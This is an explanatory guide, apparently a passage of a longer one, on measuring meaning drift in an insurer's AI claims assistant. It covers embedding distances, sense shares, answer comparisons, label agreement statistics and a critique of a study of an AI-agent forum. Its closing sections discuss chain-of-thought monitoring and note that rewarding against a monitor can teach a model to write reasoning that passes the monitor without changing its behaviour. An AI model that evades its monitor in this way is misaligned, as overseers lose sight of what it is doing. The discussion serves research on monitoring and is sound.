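The simplest measure is the cosine distance between the word's average vectors for the two months, $1-\cos(\mu_1,\mu_2)$. Some studies use $1/\cos(\mu_1,\mu_2)$ instead, which ranks words in the same order as long as the cosine is positive. In a toy version of the example, every danger use has the vector (1, 0) and every speed use has (0, 1). The averages are (0.8, 0.2) in March and (0.5, 0.5) in September, so the cosine is about 0.857 and the distance about 0.143.

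Average pairwise distance (APD) skips the averages and compares each earlier use with each later one:

$$\text{APD}(\Phi_1,\Phi_2)=\frac{1}{|\Phi_1||\Phi_2|}\sum_{x\in\Phi_1}\sum_{y\in\Phi_2}d(x,y)$$

Here $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ are the two groups of vectors, and $d$ is a distance such as cosine distance. If March has five uses, four about danger and one about speed, and September has four, two about each, there are 20 pairs. In this example, uses with the same sense are 0 apart and uses with different senses are 1 apart. The four danger uses from March each differ from two September uses, which makes eight pairs, and the one speed use differs from two, which makes two more. The APD is therefore 10/20, or 0.5.

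That number means little by itself, because a word with several senses has a high APD even when nothing changes. If the split had stayed at 80/20, the APD would have been 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. A word with a steady 50/50 split has an APD of 0.5, the same as "urgent" after its change. The auditor should therefore also calculate the average distance within each month and subtract the mean of the two from the APD. For "urgent", the distances within the months are 0.32 and 0.5, so their mean is 0.41 and the corrected score is 0.5 − 0.41 = 0.09.

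| Invented change from March to September | Distance between averages | APD | APD minus distance within months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% danger, 20% speed → the same | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 50% danger, 50% speed → the same | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80% danger, 20% speed → 50%, 50% | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Every use concerns both → half danger, half speed | 0 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

In the last row, the word's meaning changes but the distance between averages is zero. In March every customer who writes "urgent" has a dangerous problem and asks for a quick reply, so every use has the vector (0.71, 0.71). In September the word has split into two senses, with half the uses concerning only danger and half only speed. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is shorter than the March average but points in the same direction, and cosine distance ignores length.

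Measures of spread detect this split. One of them, which Periti calls DIV, is calculated by finding the mean distance of each month's uses from their own average, then taking the absolute difference between the months. In the last row it rises from 0 to 0.29. But it would give 0 if "urgent" went from 80% danger to 80% speed, because the uses would be just as spread out as before.

A word's vector can change even when its meaning hasn't. Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, point out that in models of this type every word in a text can influence the vector of every other word. A typo, a change of tone or a numeral in place of a written number can therefore shift the vector of "urgent" slightly. They advise researchers to pay attention to text length and word position, and to use relative rather than absolute vectors. If the assistant's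 replies doubled in length over the summer, the auditor could compare extracts of equal length.

XL-LEXEME is an encoder trained on the word-in-context task of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its vectors for uses that share a meaning should therefore lie closer together than those from a general-purpose encoder, even when the topics differ. Researchers often combine it with average pairwise distance (APD).

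### Comparing the shares of each sense

A distance shows that something has moved but not which sense has grown. To find out, the auditor can sort the word's uses into senses and compare how common each sense is in the two months. The usual procedure is to pool the vectors from both months, group nearby ones with a clustering program, treat each group as a sense, and count how many of each month's uses fall in each group.

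Jensen–Shannon divergence then compares the shares. Unlike Kullback–Leibler divergence, it has no direction and stays finite when a sense is new, because it compares each month with the average of the two:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

For "urgent", $P$ is (0.8, 0.2), $Q$ is (0.5, 0.5), and their average $M$ is (0.65, 0.35).

- March against the average: 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.65) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.35) ≈ 0.078
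- September against the average: 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.65) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.35) ≈ 0.068
- The mean of the two: about 0.073 bits

The divergence ranges from 0, when two months have identical shares, to 1 bit, when they have no sense in common. A value of 0.073 looks tiny even though the share of speed uses more than doubled. The divergence grows slowly at first and faster later: a swap from 80/20 to 20/80 would give about 0.278, nearly four times as much for twice the shift. An auditor should therefore always report the shares next to the divergence. It also helps to state the unit, because some software returns the square root, which is 0.27 here, or uses natural logarithms, which give 0.051.

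Another measure compares entropy, which is high when the uses are spread evenly over the senses. In the example, entropy rises from 0.72 to 1 bit, which correctly indicates that the use of "urgent" has broadened. However, if the split went from 80/20 to 20/80, the measure would show no change because both splits have the same entropy.

The main difficulty is that the groups may not correspond to senses. Some clustering programs require the number of groups in advance, and others set it automatically. Periti's survey cites experiments by Rother and colleagues in which one program, DBSCAN, was very sensitive to its distance setting and another, BIRCH, produced many small groups that had little relevance to the word's meanings. Programs can also split a single sense into several groups by topic.

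Suppose a program divides the danger uses of "urgent" into heating and roofs. In winter the shares are 60% heating, 20% roofs and 20% speed. After a hailstorm they are 20%, 60% and 20%. The word still means danger in 80% of cases, but the divergence is 0.151 bits, about twice the score for the real drift from 80/20 to 50/50.

An organisation with a written definition can avoid automatic grouping. In a 2019 method that Periti describes, Hu and colleagues assigned each use of a word to the closest meaning in the Oxford English Dictionary. The insurer can similarly compare each new use with the clear and excluded cases recorded in its reference vocabulary and assign it to the nearer group. The insurer also needs a third category for uses that resemble neither group, or it will put a new sense in one of the existing two. A claims handler should read some uses from each category to check the sorting.

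Small samples limit what this method can detect. A new sense that accounts for 2% of uses will appear twice on average in a sample of 100, and has a 13% chance of not appearing at all.

### Transport costs and substitute words

Jensen–Shannon divergence treats all senses as equally different from one another. Optimal transport takes the distances between them into account. It asks how much work it would take to turn the March distribution into the September one, as if the shares were piles of sand. The work is the amount moved times the distance, and the score, called the Wasserstein distance, is the cheapest way to do it:

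$$W=\min_{\gamma}\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,d(c_i,c'_j)$$

Here $c_i$ is the average vector of March sense $i$, $c'_j$ is the average vector of September sense $j$, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the share that moves from sense $i$ to sense $j$. The shares that leave each March sense must add up to its March share, and those that arrive at each September sense must add up to its September share.

In the main example, 0.3 of the uses move from danger to speed. If the distance between the two senses is 1, the transport distance is 0.30. In the hailstorm example, 0.4 of the uses move from heating to roofs. Both groups concern danger, so we assume they are only 0.1 apart, which gives a transport distance of 0.04. Optimal transport therefore scores the real drift well above the change of topic, whereas Jensen–Shannon divergence scored it below.

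This works only if the encoder places the two danger groups close together. If it is more sensitive to topic than to meaning, the advantage disappears. Optimal transport also has a practical benefit, as Montariol and colleagues showed in work that Periti describes. The auditor can group each month's uses separately without deciding which September group corresponds to which March group.

Word-substitution methods represent each use of a word by the words that could replace it. In Periti's example, a model could suggest "bug" or "beetle" for "fly" in a sentence about a noisy fly on someone's shoulder, and "walk" or "run" in a sentence about flying to London. For "urgent", the substitutes might be "dangerous" and "critical" in a message about a ceiling, and "quick" and "prompt" in one about a scratched table. The auditor can treat each list as a vector of word counts and then apply APD or clustering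 as before.

The lists are easy to read, and Periti found that substitutes and definitions generated by language models are promising for studying change. The lists' weakness is that opposites such as "urgent" and "routine" fit the same sentences. The model's input needs to include the original word and the customer's message, and an auditor should check that opposites don't dominate the lists.

### Asking a language model about pairs of uses

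A more direct method is to show a language model two messages and ask whether "urgent" means the same in both. The auditor draws random pairs in which both messages are from March, both are from September, or one is from each month, then compares how often the model answers "different" for each kind of pair.

A perfect judge would reproduce the toy APD figures, calling 32% of the March pairs different, 50% of the September pairs and 50% of the pairs across the months. The auditor still needs the pairs within each month to avoid mistaking the word's existing variety for drift. Mistakes by the judge tend to make a change look smaller. If it gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, at random, the March figure rises to about 36% while the other two stay at 50%. The excess attributable to the change of date then shrinks from 9 percentage points to about 7.

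Two hundred uses from each month make 40,000 possible pairs across the months, but a random sample of a few hundred would give a reasonable estimate. The judge should read some pairs in both orders, since an answer that depends on the order isn't a judgement about meaning. Periti tested ChatGPT on this task and recorded its performance at different temperatures and the answers that came back in the wrong format. An auditor should record both.

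The judge is a language model, so its judgments about "urgent" may differ from the insurer's or change over time. The insurer should use a fixed version, ideally an open-weight model that it can store, and have the model judge the March pairs again whenever it judges new ones. The insurer should not use the claims assistant as the judge, because an assistant that has come to treat danger and speed as the same kind of urgency may well answer that the ceiling and the scratched table share a meaning.

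If the insurer has a definition, it is better to ask the judge which of the recorded cases each message resembles. Asking for "same or different" leaves the judge to decide how fine a distinction to draw. A strict judge could call a leaking roof and a broken boiler different kinds of urgency, although the policy treats them alike.

### What the measures found on MoltBook

Lin and colleagues compared MoltBook, the forum of AI agents, with Reddit and PTT, and their results show how much can depend on the choice of measure. They measured drift with the CADE variant in which both sets of vectors keep changing, and also used Jaccard similarity to compare each word's 25 nearest neighbours in adjacent time slices. If two lists share $s$ of their 25 words, this similarity is $s/(50-s)$, so the scores can be converted into an approximate number of shared neighbours.

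| | MoltBook (agents) | Reddit (people) | PTT (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time slices | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 171 months |
| Drift | 0.226 | 0.120 | 0.111 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.268 | 0.384 | 0.332 |
| Shared neighbours out of 25 | about 10.6 | about 13.9 | about 12.5 |
| Autocorrelation of drift | 0.167 (p = 0.41) | 0.313 (p < 0.001) | 0.622 (p < 0.001) |
| APD with XL-LEXEME | 0.093 | 0.081 | 0.045 |

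Autocorrelation here means the correlation between how far a word moves in one interval and how far it moves in the next. Lin and colleagues computed it for the 200 words that drifted most on each forum. They argue that people's conversations build up conventions that constrain later changes in meaning, while the agents' conversations don't change their fixed weights. Human drift should therefore have a pattern over time, with little or none in the agents' drift.

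Topic and time scale alone do not explain the difference in drift. Reddit and MoltBook both have weekly slices, but drift in individual communities ranged from 0.055 to 0.100 across the eight on Reddit and from 0.172 to 0.235 across the 20 on MoltBook. Freezing one set of vectors, as in the original CADE, reduced MoltBook's score only to 0.209.

The shuffled control weakens the comparison, however. When Lin and colleagues removed the time order from the data, MoltBook still had a drift of 0.101, while PTT had 0.017. They give no such figure for Reddit. About 45% of MoltBook's score therefore appears even without time order, compared with 15% of PTT's. Subtracting the shuffled scores, which is only a crude correction, leaves 0.125 for MoltBook and 0.095 for PTT and reduces the ratio between them from about 2 to about 1.3.

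The description of this control is also ambiguous. Lin and colleagues call it a token shuffle but describe it as a reordering of time slices. Reordering PTT's months would mostly compare months that are years apart, which should raise the drift if meanings change gradually. The fall from 0.111 to 0.017 makes more sense if the shuffle mixed text from different months.

XL-LEXEME ranks the forums in the same order as CADE but shows a much smaller gap. MoltBook's drift is 88% higher than Reddit's when measured with CADE, while its APD from XL-LEXEME is only 15% higher. Lin and colleagues treat the matching order as confirmation, but they don't report subtracting the distance within each time slice. Without that step, APD can be high simply because words have varied uses.

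The two measures also barely agree on which words moved. Among the 500 words with the highest CADE drift, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.106 on MoltBook and 0.104 on Reddit, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On PTT it was −0.203, though it was positive within both content words and grammatical words when Lin and colleagues analyzed them separately. Looking only at high-drift words tends to lower a correlation, so agreement across the whole vocabulary may be better. Even so, an auditor checking whether a particular word had drifted could get opposite answers from the two methods.

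Other young forums raise further doubts. Chirper, a second forum of AI agents, had a drift of 0.135, only slightly above Reddit's 0.120. r/vibecoding, a new human community on Reddit, had a drift of 0.461 in its first eight weeks, about twice MoltBook's. Lin and colleagues set this figure aside because the community was growing quickly, from 25 documents in its first week to 644 in its sixth. But the MoltBook data also cover that forum's first eight weeks, so some of MoltBook's drift may also be due to its newness.

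Lin and colleagues included r/vibecoding to test whether a forum's age could explain the autocorrelation result. Its autocorrelation was 0.082, about half of MoltBook's 0.167, but it was statistically significant (p < 0.001) and MoltBook's was not. They take this as a sign that age alone doesn't explain the difference between agents and people. That doesn't follow, because one estimate can be significant and the other not without the two differing significantly. They would have to test the difference between the forums directly. The 95% intervals overlap (0.013 to 0.152 for r/vibecoding and 0.113 to 0.216 for MoltBook), and the agents have the higher estimate, whereas the argument depends on them having the lower one.

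The short time span is also a problem. Eight slices give seven distances per word, which leaves only six pairs of consecutive distances for estimating a correlation. When Lin and colleagues cut the human data into windows of eight slices, the average autocorrelation fell to 0.039 on PTT and 0.021 on Reddit, both below MoltBook's 0.167. They emphasise that the shortened Reddit estimate hardly overlaps with MoltBook's, but the agents again have the higher value. The 0.021 is also hard to reconcile with the 0.313 in their main comparison, which comes from a Reddit window of the same length.

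The study is reasonable evidence that word contexts vary more from week to week on MoltBook than on established human forums. It gives little support to the claim that agents lack the kind of semantic memory that human communities have. The shuffled control is the most useful part for an auditor, who cannot interpret a drift score of 0.226 without knowing that the same data give 0.101 when the time order is removed.

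### Choosing a measure

The insurer has a few hundred uses of "urgent" a month and a glossary entry with recorded cases. It should match the uses to those cases and compare the shares, so that it can answer the question raised by the policy. APD is a useful second check because it doesn't depend on the categories being right. An organisation with other data may need a different measure.

| Available data | Suitable measure | What can go wrong |
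|---|---|---|
| Tens of millions of words per period, many terms to screen | One vector per word, with rotation on anchor words or CADE | Senses merge; repeated text looks like drift |
| The same, when the auditor wants readable evidence | Overlap of nearest neighbours | Related words that drift together look stable |
| A few hundred uses per period, one main sense | Distance between average contextual vectors | A word can split into two senses while its average stays put |
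| A few hundred uses per period, several senses | APD minus the distance within periods | Changes in topic, length or style raise the score |
| A few hundred uses and a glossary with recorded cases | Shares of each sense, compared by Jensen–Shannon divergence | New senses end up in old categories |
| A few hundred uses and no list of senses | Clustering with optimal transport | Groups follow topics rather than meanings |
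| A few dozen uses that people can also read | Substitute words or a language model's judgement of pairs | Opposites fit the same sentence; the judge makes errors or changes |

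## Measuring change in whole answers and in decisions

A measure based on the word "urgent" covers only the sentences that contain it. Suppose a customer writes in March that the boiler has failed in a frost, and the assistant replies, "A repairer will be with you this afternoon." In September it replies to the same message, "Please tell us if the house gets colder." Neither reply contains "urgent", so the auditor has to compare the whole answers to detect the change.

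Comparing answers isn't always enough. If the owner of a scratched table starts to get the same standard letter as a family without heating, the wording of the letter is the same and only the recipients have changed. The auditor therefore has to compare decisions on the same claims.

### Distance between two answers

An encoder can represent a whole answer as a single embedding. The auditor sends a fixed probe at both dates, embeds the two answers and takes the cosine distance between them. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, use a scaled form:

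$$\Delta_{\text{semantic}}=\frac{1-\cos(e_0,e_t)}{2}$$

Here $e_0$ is the embedding of the baseline answer and $e_t$ is the embedding of the later answer. The score is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point in opposite directions. A cosine similarity of 0.8 gives a score of 0.1 on this scale but an ordinary cosine distance of 0.2, so an auditor who borrows a threshold needs to know which measure it was set for.

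Sahoo and colleagues designed the "Goal Drift Index" for a model that repeatedly revises its own answers to coding, mathematics and truthfulness questions. The index combines four scores: the semantic distance (weight 0.38), a Wasserstein distance between collections of answer embeddings (0.29), changes in format such as length and lists (0.21), and changes in word frequency (0.12). An index above 0.44 triggers an alert.

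With these weights, the semantic distance can't trigger the alarm alone. It adds 0.19 when two embeddings are at a right angle and at most 0.38, when they point in opposite directions. The Wasserstein score would often rise too, since it uses the same kind of embeddings, but a change of meaning in an otherwise familiar answer could easily stay under the threshold. The calibration is also unclear, because *SAHOO* gives its size as both six and 18 tasks, and the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%. An insurer can reuse the distance formula but should set its own weights and threshold.

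The word-frequency score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the word frequencies of the two answers, so it ignores word order. "We will treat your claim as urgent" and "We will not treat your claim as urgent" score only about 0.07 bits. The first of these sentences and "A repairer is coming out today" share no words, so they score the maximum of 1 bit, although they mean much the same for the customer.

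### Opposite answers with close embeddings

Embeddings should handle the paraphrase better, but they also have trouble with "not". Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People rated a paraphrase of this sentence 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. Across nine embedding models, the sentence's cosine with its paraphrase ranged from 0.82 to 0.95, and its cosine with its negation ranged from 0.93 to 0.97. Eight models scored the negation as more similar than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally.

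One of those models gave the negated pair a cosine similarity of 0.94. On SAHOO's scale, this is a semantic distance of 0.03, which would add about 0.01 to an index with an alarm threshold of 0.44.

Cao then ran the test on a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, using software to negate the first sentence of each pair. For pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8, the models placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to its partner in 51.57% of cases. For pairs rated above 0.8, they placed it closer to its partner in 77.25% of cases, so they failed on more than a fifth of near-paraphrases. The software made only simple negations, so replies such as "we are unable to treat this as urgent" may give different results.

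Longer answers can make the problem worse. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long sentence about grant funding. The versions differ by two unimportant words and have a cosine of 0.96. When one of them was negated, the cosine was 0.98.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the weakness to the distributional hypothesis, since a sentence and its negation have nearly the same context. It reports that further training on artificial examples improved results on negation tests without much loss elsewhere. Cao instead gives more weight to the numbers in an embedding that change with negation, which also helped.

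Both remedies suggest that embeddings contain information that the usual distance barely captures. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found this directly in models that match text to images. Adding "not" moved a text embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction, but the similarity score did not capture the shift. A program trained to find such a direction might therefore detect a reversal that cosine distance misses.

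### Comparing two collections of answers

A single pair of answers can differ by chance, so it is better to compare many answers from each date. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does this with a kernel, which is a formula for how alike two answers are:

$$\text{MMD}=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are March answers, $y$ and $y'$ are September answers, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. If nothing has changed, answers are as alike across the months as within them, and the MMD is close to 0. When the kernel is one minus cosine distance, the MMD is exactly twice the difference between the average pairwise distance across months and the average distance within months. To get a p-value, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two months many times and counts how often the shuffled groups give an MMD at least as large as the real one.

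The kernel, which scores how similar two answers are, determines which changes the test can detect. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) use a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word). They sampled about ten answers to each of 25 prompts and checked whether the test could detect that a model's weights had been compressed or that a hidden watermark had been added to its text. It detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. For less than a dollar each, they also tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that the output of 11 differed from that of the weights Meta had released.

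This result is not enough for an audit of meaning, because the test responds to any change in wording. In another experiment by Gao and colleagues, briefly training a model on computer code changed its continuations of Wikipedia text enough for the test to detect the difference. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test rarely detected compressed weights in smaller models, and that different serving software can produce a large MMD even when the model is the same.

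A kernel can also compare decisions. *AgentProv* (2026), which studies which tool a model chooses, uses a kernel that equals 1 only when two samples come from the same prompt template and show the same choice. For the insurer, the kernel would equal 1 only when two replies give the same claim the same label, whatever their wording. Suppose the assistant labels one claim urgent in 30% of runs in March and 80% in September. The MMD for that claim is 2 × 0.5², or 0.5. A fall from 80% to 30% would give the same score, so the auditor has to compare the two percentages to see the direction of the change.

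Wasserstein distance can compare collections of answer embeddings as well as shares of senses. If nine answers in ten don't change and the tenth moves by 0.5, the score is 0.05. The calculation matches March answers to September ones, so the auditor can start by reading the pairs that are furthest apart. However, it uses the same embeddings, so the distance may still be very small when an answer gains a "not".

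An auditor with many answers to compare can first sort them into groups. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that groups baseline texts by their embeddings, assigns later texts to the nearest group and compares each group's share of the baseline and later texts. Most of the team worked for the monitoring company Fiddler AI. In their tests, sensitivity improved with more groups but levelled off at between six and ten. Much of the drift they created was a different mix of news categories or comment types, so the results show that the method detects changes of subject, but not that it detects changes of meaning within the same subject.

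### Training a classifier to tell old from new

The auditor can also train a program on some of the claims to predict whether an answer comes from March or September, then test it on the rest. With equal numbers from each month, random guessing gives 50% accuracy, and reliably higher accuracy means the answers differ.

These classifiers can be very sensitive. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained one on 10,000 answers from each of five chat models. It identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In telling apart four sizes of the same model, accuracy was 59.8%, against 25% for guessing. In telling apart two settings for how one model chooses its words, accuracy was at most 59.6%, against 50% for guessing.

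The signal came from both style and content. Accuracy hardly fell when Sun and colleagues shuffled the words of each answer, and it stayed above 90% after another model rephrased or translated the text. Newer models may be harder to tell apart, since *Beyond Via* (2026) found signs that the differences between them are narrowing.

High accuracy is poor evidence that a meaning has changed, and a serious change in decisions can score far below a trivial change in style. If the September assistant ends every reply with "Warm regards" instead of "Kind regards", a classifier can reach 100%. If instead the only change is to the assistant's labels on 36 of 200 claims, a classifier that reads the claim and the label can do no better than guess on the other 164, so its best possible accuracy is (36 + 82)/200, or 59%.

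| Measure | What it detects | Can it name what changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance between answers | A change in topic, tone or content | No; the auditor has to read the pair |
| Word-frequency divergence | New vocabulary | It can list the words, but not their meanings |
| MMD on wording | Almost any change in the text | No |
| MMD on decisions | A change in how often each claim gets each label | It can point to the claims, but not the direction |
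| Wasserstein distance | A group of answers that has moved | It can point to pairs of answers to read |
| Classifier | Any regular difference between the dates | Sometimes, through the words it relies on |

A score also doesn't show why an answer changed. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) argues that a single text distance can't distinguish a conflict of meaning from an unspecified local scope or from information missing elsewhere. If the September reply about the boiler is far from the March one, the assistant may be using "urgent" in a different sense, or it may no longer receive the weather forecast.

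### The application test

An application test asks the system to apply a term to the same fixed cases at two dates and compares its verdicts. For "urgent", the auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the claims from the reference vocabulary's clear, excluded and borderline cases, and add more of each kind.
2. Record the correct ruling on every claim before running the test.
3. Send each claim in a new conversation, with the same instructions and settings at both dates, and ask for "urgent" or "not urgent".
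4. Repeat each claim an odd number of times, say 11, and take the majority verdict.
5. Count the claims that kept their label, moved in or moved out.
6. Read every claim that moved and compare it with its ruling.

The first step should include real mistakes made by claims handlers. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) asked models whether examples followed the rule of a grid puzzle. Wrong examples made by people were generally harder for the models to reject than ones made by software.

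Suppose the insurer runs 200 claims and gets these results:

| | Later: urgent | Later: not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline: urgent** | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| **Baseline: not urgent** | 30 | 110 | 140 |
| **Total** | 84 | 116 | 200 |

The number of urgent claims rose by 24, but 36 claims changed label, because 30 became urgent and 6 stopped being urgent. Similarly, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual study in which fixed prompts revealed faults that an overall correctness score would hide, including a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next.

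Agreement, the share of claims that kept their label, is (54 + 110)/200, or 82%. The other 18% is what *RADE* (2026) calls behavioural drift, the probability that two versions of a system choose different outcomes for the same request.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If the two sets of labels had the same totals but no other connection, both would say "urgent" for 0.30 × 0.42 = 12.6% of claims and "not urgent" for 0.70 × 0.58 = 40.6%. Chance agreement is therefore 53.2%, and

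$$\kappa=\frac{0.82-0.532}{1-0.532}\approx0.62.$$

The assistant achieved about 62% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

McNemar's statistic uses only the claims that moved. If the assistant's rule hasn't changed and its answers merely vary from run to run, a claim is as likely to move in as out. With $b$ claims moving in and $c$ moving out, the statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(30-6)^2}{36}=16.$$

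A value above 3.84 has a p-value below 0.05, and a value of 16 has one below 0.0001. Random variation alone is a poor explanation for such a one-sided result. However, the calculation assumes that the claims are independent, and thirty near-copies of the scratched-table message would provide little more evidence than one claim. An insurer that repeats the test every month also needs a stricter threshold.

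Agreement and kappa can't replace this test, because neither measures direction. Here are three ways in which the same 36 changes could have fallen:

| Moved in | Moved out | Agreement | Kappa | McNemar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | 82% | 0.57 | 0 |
| 30 | 6 | 82% | 0.62 | 16 |
| 36 | 0 | 82% | 0.63 | 36 |

Agreement is the same in every row, but kappa rises slightly as the changes become more one-sided. An auditor who relied on kappa would therefore be least concerned about the row with the clearest evidence of drift.

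A McNemar score of 0 doesn't prove that the meaning is stable either. If the 18 claims that moved in all came from impatient customers and the 18 that moved out were all emergencies, the meaning would have changed drastically while the total stayed the same. Suppose that, of the 30 claims that actually moved in, 25 come from customers who only want speed and 5 are borderline, while the 6 that moved out are all borderline. This would suggest that the assistant has widened "urgent" to include wanting speed.

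The direction of a wrong change also determines who it harms. Wrongly adding a claim to the urgent group wastes a repairer's visit, but a family can be left without heating if their claim is wrongly removed. *RADE* points out that an update may also improve outcomes. If all 30 claims had been urgent under the written rulings, the same table would show a correction.

### What the system says and what it does

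Asking the assistant what "urgent" means takes much less work than running 200 claims. A changed definition is a useful warning, but an unchanged one is weak evidence of stability, especially if the assistant can copy it from its instructions.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* measured how often models fail to apply concepts they can define. It tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. For the concepts they had defined correctly, the models failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to write an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. The reported failure rate for classification was 0.55, but on that scale 1 means chance performance, so the models answered about 27% of the yes-or-no questions incorrectly.

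Classification is closest to what the claims assistant does, so 27% is the most relevant figure. That figure doesn't transfer directly to an insurer, because the concepts were different and some cases were open to dispute. For example, experts had to label Reddit posts for psychological biases.

Beger and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models worked out the rule of a grid puzzle from examples, wrote it as a computer program and used it in other tasks. The program and the answer to another task agreed 99.1% of the time when both were correct, but only 21.1% of the time when the program was correct and the answer was wrong.

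The 21.1% figure means that most of these errors didn't come from applying the written rule consistently. It doesn't measure how often models contradict themselves, because a wrong answer will normally conflict with a correct program. Error rates are more informative about that. GPT-5.4 accepted 8% of the human-made wrong examples in the older puzzles and 47% in a new set, although these figures include puzzles for which its program was wrong.

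The study also supports testing a term with several tasks. On 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed, five different tasks, tried once each, exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for one task repeated five times. The insurer could ask the assistant to label claims, write an urgent claim, and change a routine claim into an urgent one.

### Scoring free text with a model judge

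The application test is easy to score when the assistant returns a label. A reply such as "Please tell us if the house gets colder" has no label, so somebody has to decide whether it treats the claim as urgent. A second language model can act as the judge. It receives the customer's message, the reply, the written definition and the recorded cases, and returns a verdict and the sentence that verdict is based on. The auditor should hide the date of each reply from the judge.

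Running 200 claims 11 times at each of two dates produces 4,400 replies, and judging each reply three times takes 13,200 calls. Repeating the judgments is worthwhile because a judge's verdict can vary between runs. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models produce outputs and then judge them. They reran 200 of these tests five times, and on average 92.3% of the runs matched the most common result.

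As with pairs of uses, judging errors hide drift. If the judge misreads 10% of replies at random in the 200-claim example, the expected number of claims that appear to move in rises from 30 to about 39, and the number that appear to move out rises from 6 to about 20. Agreement falls from 82% to about 70%, so the assistant looks less stable than it is. McNemar's statistic falls from 16 to about 6, so the evidence of a one-sided change weakens.

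Claims handlers should therefore assess a sample of the same replies, with enough from each date to estimate the judge's error rate for that date. If the judge is more lenient towards the longer replies that the assistant writes in September, its errors will look like drift.

An assistant's agreement with itself is poor evidence that its labels are right, although letting it check them would be cheaper. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that models with higher self-agreement also reproduced more of the clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed (p = 0.036). This correlation was between models; within a single model, self-agreement on a concept didn't predict mistakes on it (p = 0.66). The result doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes, but it gives an insurer no reason to treat consistency as a sign of accuracy.

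## Language drift in the reasoning text of models trained by reinforcement learning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For the boiler claim, the assistant might write: "Boiler failed. Frost tonight. No other heating. Danger within 24 hours, so urgent." Each word becomes part of the model's input for the next one, so later steps can build on earlier ones.

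An auditor can search a model's reasoning text for the reason behind a label, and developers can monitor it for misbehaviour. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to monitor this text an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy because it helps the company catch misbehaviour. Both uses depend on the words meaning what the reader thinks they mean.

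Language drift occurs when a model's text moves away from ordinary human language during training, in wording, grammar or meaning. It is broader than semantic drift. For example, if the assistant stops writing "the" in its reasoning, its language has drifted, even though "urgent" may still mean what it did before.

### Why the reward leaves the wording free

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), the score is based on something a program can check, usually whether the final answer is correct. An insurer could train its assistant this way by awarding 1 when the assistant's label matches a claims handler's ruling and 0 when it doesn't.

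That score ignores the wording of the reasoning. If $x$ is the claim, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the correct label, the model $\pi$ gives the correct label with probability

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z).$$

The sum covers every text the model could write before the label. Suppose there are only two such texts, a plain explanation and a string of odd words, and the correct label follows each 90% of the time. A model that writes the plain explanation in 80% of attempts scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.9. A model that writes it in 10% of attempts scores 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9, which is also 0.9.

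Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) leaves less freedom, because it trains the model to reproduce complete examples, including their reasoning.

Developers could add a penalty for odd wording, but this can make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker warns that this happens when a monitor of the reasoning is used as part of the reward. A model could learn to write text that passes the monitor without changing what it does. The speaker adds that models already use some words in idiosyncratic ways, and that it is unclear how much this hinders monitoring.

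### "Disclaim", "marinade" and "illusions"

The best-known examples come from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes a passage in which o3 wrote "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" and then repeated "overshadows", "illusion" and "disclaim" more than ten times. In another passage, o3 repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim", wrote that it was going insane, and then returned to the question in readable English.

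"Marinade" appeared 8,344 times as often in o3's reasoning about science questions as in ordinary human text. This is lexical drift, but the word's frequency doesn't show whether it meant anything.

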